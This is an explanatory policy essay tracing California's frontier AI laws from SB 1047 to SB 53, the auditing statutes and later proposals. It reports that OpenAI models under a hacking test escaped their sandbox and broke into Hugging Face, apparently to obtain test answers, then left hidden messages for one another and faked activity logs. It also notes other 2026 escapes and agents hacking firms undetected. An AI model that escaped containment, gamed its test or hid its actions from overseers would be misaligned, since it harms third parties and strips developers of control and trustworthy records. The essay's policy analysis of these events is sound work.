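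The report concluded that laws should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute may work best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention. It said lawmakers should be able to change the threshold or replace the measure altogether. It cited the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Under the Act, regulators can also consider test results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to models below the threshold. People who commented on the draft disagreed about whether compute thresholds were necessary, but all acknowledged that the thresholds had significant flaws.

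The chapter wrongly presents SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs as an alternative to counting operations, when the bill required both. This omission hides how closely the bill resembled the compute-based rules that the chapter criticises.

### What happened to the threshold?

SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had objected to. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's $100 million cost test and instead applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

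Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrated on the largest models and added a test of the developer's size, based on revenue. That test is in tension with the California report, which had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because small developers can build risky models. One possible defence is that SB 53 mainly requires companies above the threshold to publish and follow their own safety plans, so a badly drawn threshold does less damage to innovation. But this defence doesn't address the public's false sense of security about the models below the threshold.

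Singer and Phillips-Robins acknowledged that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. They also warned that better methods could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. In October 2025, only a few models were thought to exceed it, but Singer and Phillips-Robins expected models from other major laboratories to do so soon.

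Anthropic has since shown that the warning was justified. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes the training that follows the first, most expensive stage, so SB 53's wider way of counting would still leave these models below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on the post that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

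The 10^26 test may therefore still cover the most powerful models, but it misses others that are close behind or that led the field when they came out. SB 1047 would have missed them too. The state could have lowered the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million minimum, which pays for a larger training run as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 has no such minimum, but its compute threshold is no easier to change. The Department of Technology will only report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need updating.

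Since June 2026, Anthropic itself has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the same figure as in the European law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed it trained its models more efficiently. A lower threshold would help until better methods made it outdated too.

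### Does this vindicate regulating by use?

Newsom was right that size is a weak measure of danger. Anthropic's figures give less support to his prediction about specialised models, because the Claude models below the threshold are general-purpose systems from one of the richest developers. A law could cover them with a lower compute threshold or with tests of what they can do.

Rules based on use make sense for a system that screens job applicants or handles medical records, because the employer or hospital knows what the system is for. They are much weaker against someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a biological weapon, since that person will not disclose that purpose and the chatbot is not in an obviously high-risk setting. They also do little about a model that causes damage before anyone has put it to use. In 2026, models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses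 in outside platforms in dozens of incidents, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

By then Newsom had largely moved away from the position in his veto message. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop safety recommendations, some of which had been part of SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a "change of tune". The recommendations his administration published on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are not yet law. The testing requirement goes beyond SB 1047, which let each developer design its own tests. Applying the baseline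 to every company would answer the objection about size, but it would also revive the worry about burdening small developers that had led Wiener to include a threshold.

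## What lessons did Carnegie's authors draw, and have they held up?

Kohler and Klaus wrote their four lessons for people debating the next bill. California has since enacted SB 53 and two laws on AI auditing. In July 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems, which challenged the lessons more severely than Kohler and Klaus could have planned.

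### Say how likely the harm is, and what burden is acceptable

Kohler and Klaus thought people had too often treated SB 1047 as a simple trade-off between innovation and regulation. They thought most supporters and opponents wanted both innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and how near the harms were. They asked opponents of regulation to be explicit about the "severity, likelihood, and imminence" of the harms they expected, and supporters to say how far they would "burden or curtail" the development and use of models.

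This would have clarified only part of the 2024 dispute. OpenAI objected to a state handling national security, and Mozilla feared that the bill would concentrate the industry. People could hold either view whether they put the chance of a catastrophe at one percent or twenty. Nobody had a sound way to estimate that chance, and demanding estimates favours those who gain from delay, unless rough ones are accepted.

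Anthropic came closest to doing what Kohler and Klaus asked when it wrote in August 2024 that serious misuse might be one to three years away, a forecast with dates that can be checked. In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom cited "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", along with AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. These cases don't quite match the misuse Anthropic described, because the bioweapons cases were attempts and the agents acted without instructions. But the forecast has held up better than the letter in which eight House Democrats called the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

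Supporters have since become more open about the burdens they would accept. On 3 September 2026, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for the leading companies to slow down, but he did not ask for a pause, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The opponents have changed their positions less. After the OpenAI incident, Mission Local asked the House Democrats about their letter, and most declined to comment or did not reply.

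### Keep a mandatory baseline

The second lesson was to preserve what Kohler and Klaus called SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. Companies would have room to build and refine their models, but the law would require a minimum of openness and diligence so that outsiders could understand the risks and help decide what to do about them. They cited public opinion in support, writing that Californians reported "a mix of worry and guarded optimism" about AI. They gave no figures, so their article does not show how many people were worried or whether those people wanted a law like SB 1047.

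SB 53 is the obvious test of this lesson. Singer and Phillips-Robins say it has "a lighter touch" than SB 1047, and the two bills differ greatly.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published protocol, plus a duty of reasonable care and a ban on release if an unreasonable risk remained | Published framework that the company must follow, with no set standard for its contents |
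| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mainly for events that caused injury, death or catastrophe |
| Cluster operators | Had to identify large customers and be able to cut them off | No requirement |
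| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent, and only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has some requirements that SB 1047 did not. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 used the term "mass casualties" without giving a figure.

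The fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face one. But the state can fine a company for a false statement before anyone is hurt, which SB 1047's final text did not allow.

The main weakness is verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law requires companies to keep their own commitments but has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

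Kohler and Klaus compared AI with medical research and car engineering, where a culture of responsibility developed within the industry over many years. Those industries also have outside inspectors and regulators who can keep a product off the market. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a similar contrast with nuclear power, which governments control through inspections, verification and continuous monitoring.

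The lesson has held up well as a political forecast. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a system isolated from the open internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

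At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the incident fit the law's definition of a reportable one. The law has four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet some of these conditions but doubted that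 it met them all.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. In July, they wrote that it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide anything. In late August, the research nonprofit METR reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence strengthens the case for deception, but the risk of catastrophe remains the hardest condition to meet.

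Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition mostly supports him. It covered critical failures of a developer's controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and it did not require deception or exempt evaluations. The escape looks like a clear failure of controls. OpenAI would still have had to accept that the incident "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. That is debatable, since the models were stealing test answers, but easier to accept because they had shown they could break into an outside company unprompted.

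Wiener is probably right about the definition, but his claim also assumes that OpenAI used enough computing for its models to be covered. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that the compute threshold left the incident outside the rules, SB 1047 would have missed it too.

A report under SB 1047 would have gone to the attorney general, with no guarantee that the public would see it. The bill required developers to assess a model before using it but exempted evaluations, so this requirement would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test. OpenAI would still have had to secure the model and be able to shut it down.

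Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that criticism of the veto ignored SB 53, which Wiener had also written and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Her reply is only partly convincing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general revise some of the law's definitions, but legislators removed that power, so updating those definitions requires another bill.

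Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the House Democrats who had written to Newsom in 2024, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna argued that regulation belonged at the federal level, and wanted an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident. His answer has the same gap it had in 2024, because Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, though unfinished.

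### Does tort law already require reasonable care?

Kohler and Klaus's third lesson was that people debating SB 1047 had overlooked existing law. They wrote that the common law of torts already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. After the August amendments, they argued, the bill would mainly have clarified how to meet that standard and "would not have imposed a completely new standard." They wanted future debates to focus less on whether to create liability and more on what careful practice looks like.

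The general duty comes from California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. That rule is broad enough to cover an AI developer. It is much less certain how the duty applies when someone else misuses the product. People do not usually have to protect strangers from another person's wrongdoing unless they helped create the danger or have a special relationship with one of the people involved.

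A developer can still be liable for misuse that it should have foreseen. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose prize contest had led teenagers to race along a freeway, killing another driver. The teenagers' reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest. An AI company that has published warnings about its model's ability to help with biological weapons would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. But a court might see a large difference between careless teenagers and a terrorist who has spent months planning an attack.

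Victims would also have to prove causation. An attacker might have used textbooks, search engines and several companies' models. Each company could then argue that the attack would have happened without its help, or that better safeguards would not have prevented it. SB 1047 would not have solved this problem, because it also required that the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

Some victims could lose even if they proved carelessness, because negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. A cyberattack on a power grid could cause many such losses.

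The largest difference is timing. A company that skips its safety tests owes nothing in tort until someone is injured. A court can then award money, but the harm may be greater than any company could pay for. Kohler and Klaus acknowledged this when they described the existing system as "private judgment calls anticipating retrospective liability", and they accepted that the bill would have given the state more power.

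Their argument therefore works for SB 1047's standard of care but fails for much of the rest of the bill. Tort law does not require anyone to publish a protocol, hire an auditor, build a shutdown capability or check who is renting a computing cluster, though a careful company might choose to do some of these things to protect itself. The argument is stronger for the final text than for earlier versions, because the August limits on fines brought the penalties closer to how tort law works.

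SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Developers' liability for harm therefore still rests mainly on the law that Kohler and Klaus described. SB 53 may help future claimants a little, because if a company breaks its published safety framework, they can cite the framework as a standard the company failed to meet.

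The Hugging Face case shows how hard such a claim could be to prove. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably have committed a crime. OpenAI did not intend the attack, so a claim would more naturally rest on negligence, and Hugging Face would have to show that the test was run carelessly. OpenAI holds much of the evidence. It allowed outside researchers to investigate, but they agreed, at its request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A lawsuit might force the company to hand over more, but only long after the event.

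### Could audits help standards develop?

The fourth lesson concerned provisions that received less attention in 2024, chiefly the yearly audits and statements of compliance. Critics had said that auditors would have no agreed best practices to audit against, and that the requirement would "prematurely calcify" a young field. Kohler and Klaus replied that independent checks could help flexible standards develop, show developers what tort law required of them, and increase public confidence.

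Lawmakers at first decided not to require third-party audits. An early version of SB 53 required them for some systems, but lawmakers removed the provision before the bill passed. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission and on terms it had agreed to. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' report but said it did not really discuss OpenAI's "organizational failures".

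On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited, and Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary. Illinois had gone further in July by requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers.

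Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. SB 1047's audits would have begun sixteen months before that. The order also asked the agency for advice on four possible changes:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
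- having them check the safety documents that companies file with the state
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control

The November recommendations included the outside checks and the shutdown power, as well as wider incident reporting. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

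In early December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed the Assure Act, a bill that would place outside auditors in major AI companies and bring more companies under the state's rules (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the bill would also let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency. A Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), *加州擬立法派稽核員進駐 AI 實驗室 最重可下令強制停練*, adds that companies would face a safety review every 90 days and an assessment before any major release. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the bill, and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author.

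The 2024 objection about missing standards remains. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers struggling with two problems: general-purpose systems are hard to audit because people can use them for almost anything, and auditors have a conflict of interest when they work for the companies they check. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators. According to 林's account, the Assure Act would address part of the conflict by having the state assign the auditors, but the state would still need enough skilled auditors.

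Kohler and Klaus expected audits to help create standards. California has started with standards for auditors and left compulsory audits for later, while Illinois has started by requiring audits. The Illinois law may provide the first real evidence on whether audits improve practice or merely produce paperwork.

### Carnegie's report on carrying out SB 53

Kohler and Klaus returned to these questions in November 2026 in Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, written with Singer, Ziosi and others. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence under uncertainty. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The report offers guidance on decisions the law left open, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should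 sort through information about incidents.

The report traces "trust but verify" to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from the following month, also credits the California Report with the approach. But Kohler and Klaus had used the phrase for SB 1047 eight months earlier. The change in its meaning matters more than who used it first, because the phrase described a bill that required yearly audits in 2024 and a law without that requirement by 2026.

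Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" but write that California must also strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their approach still leaves companies to design their own safety practices. Eight days after the report came out, Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards itself.
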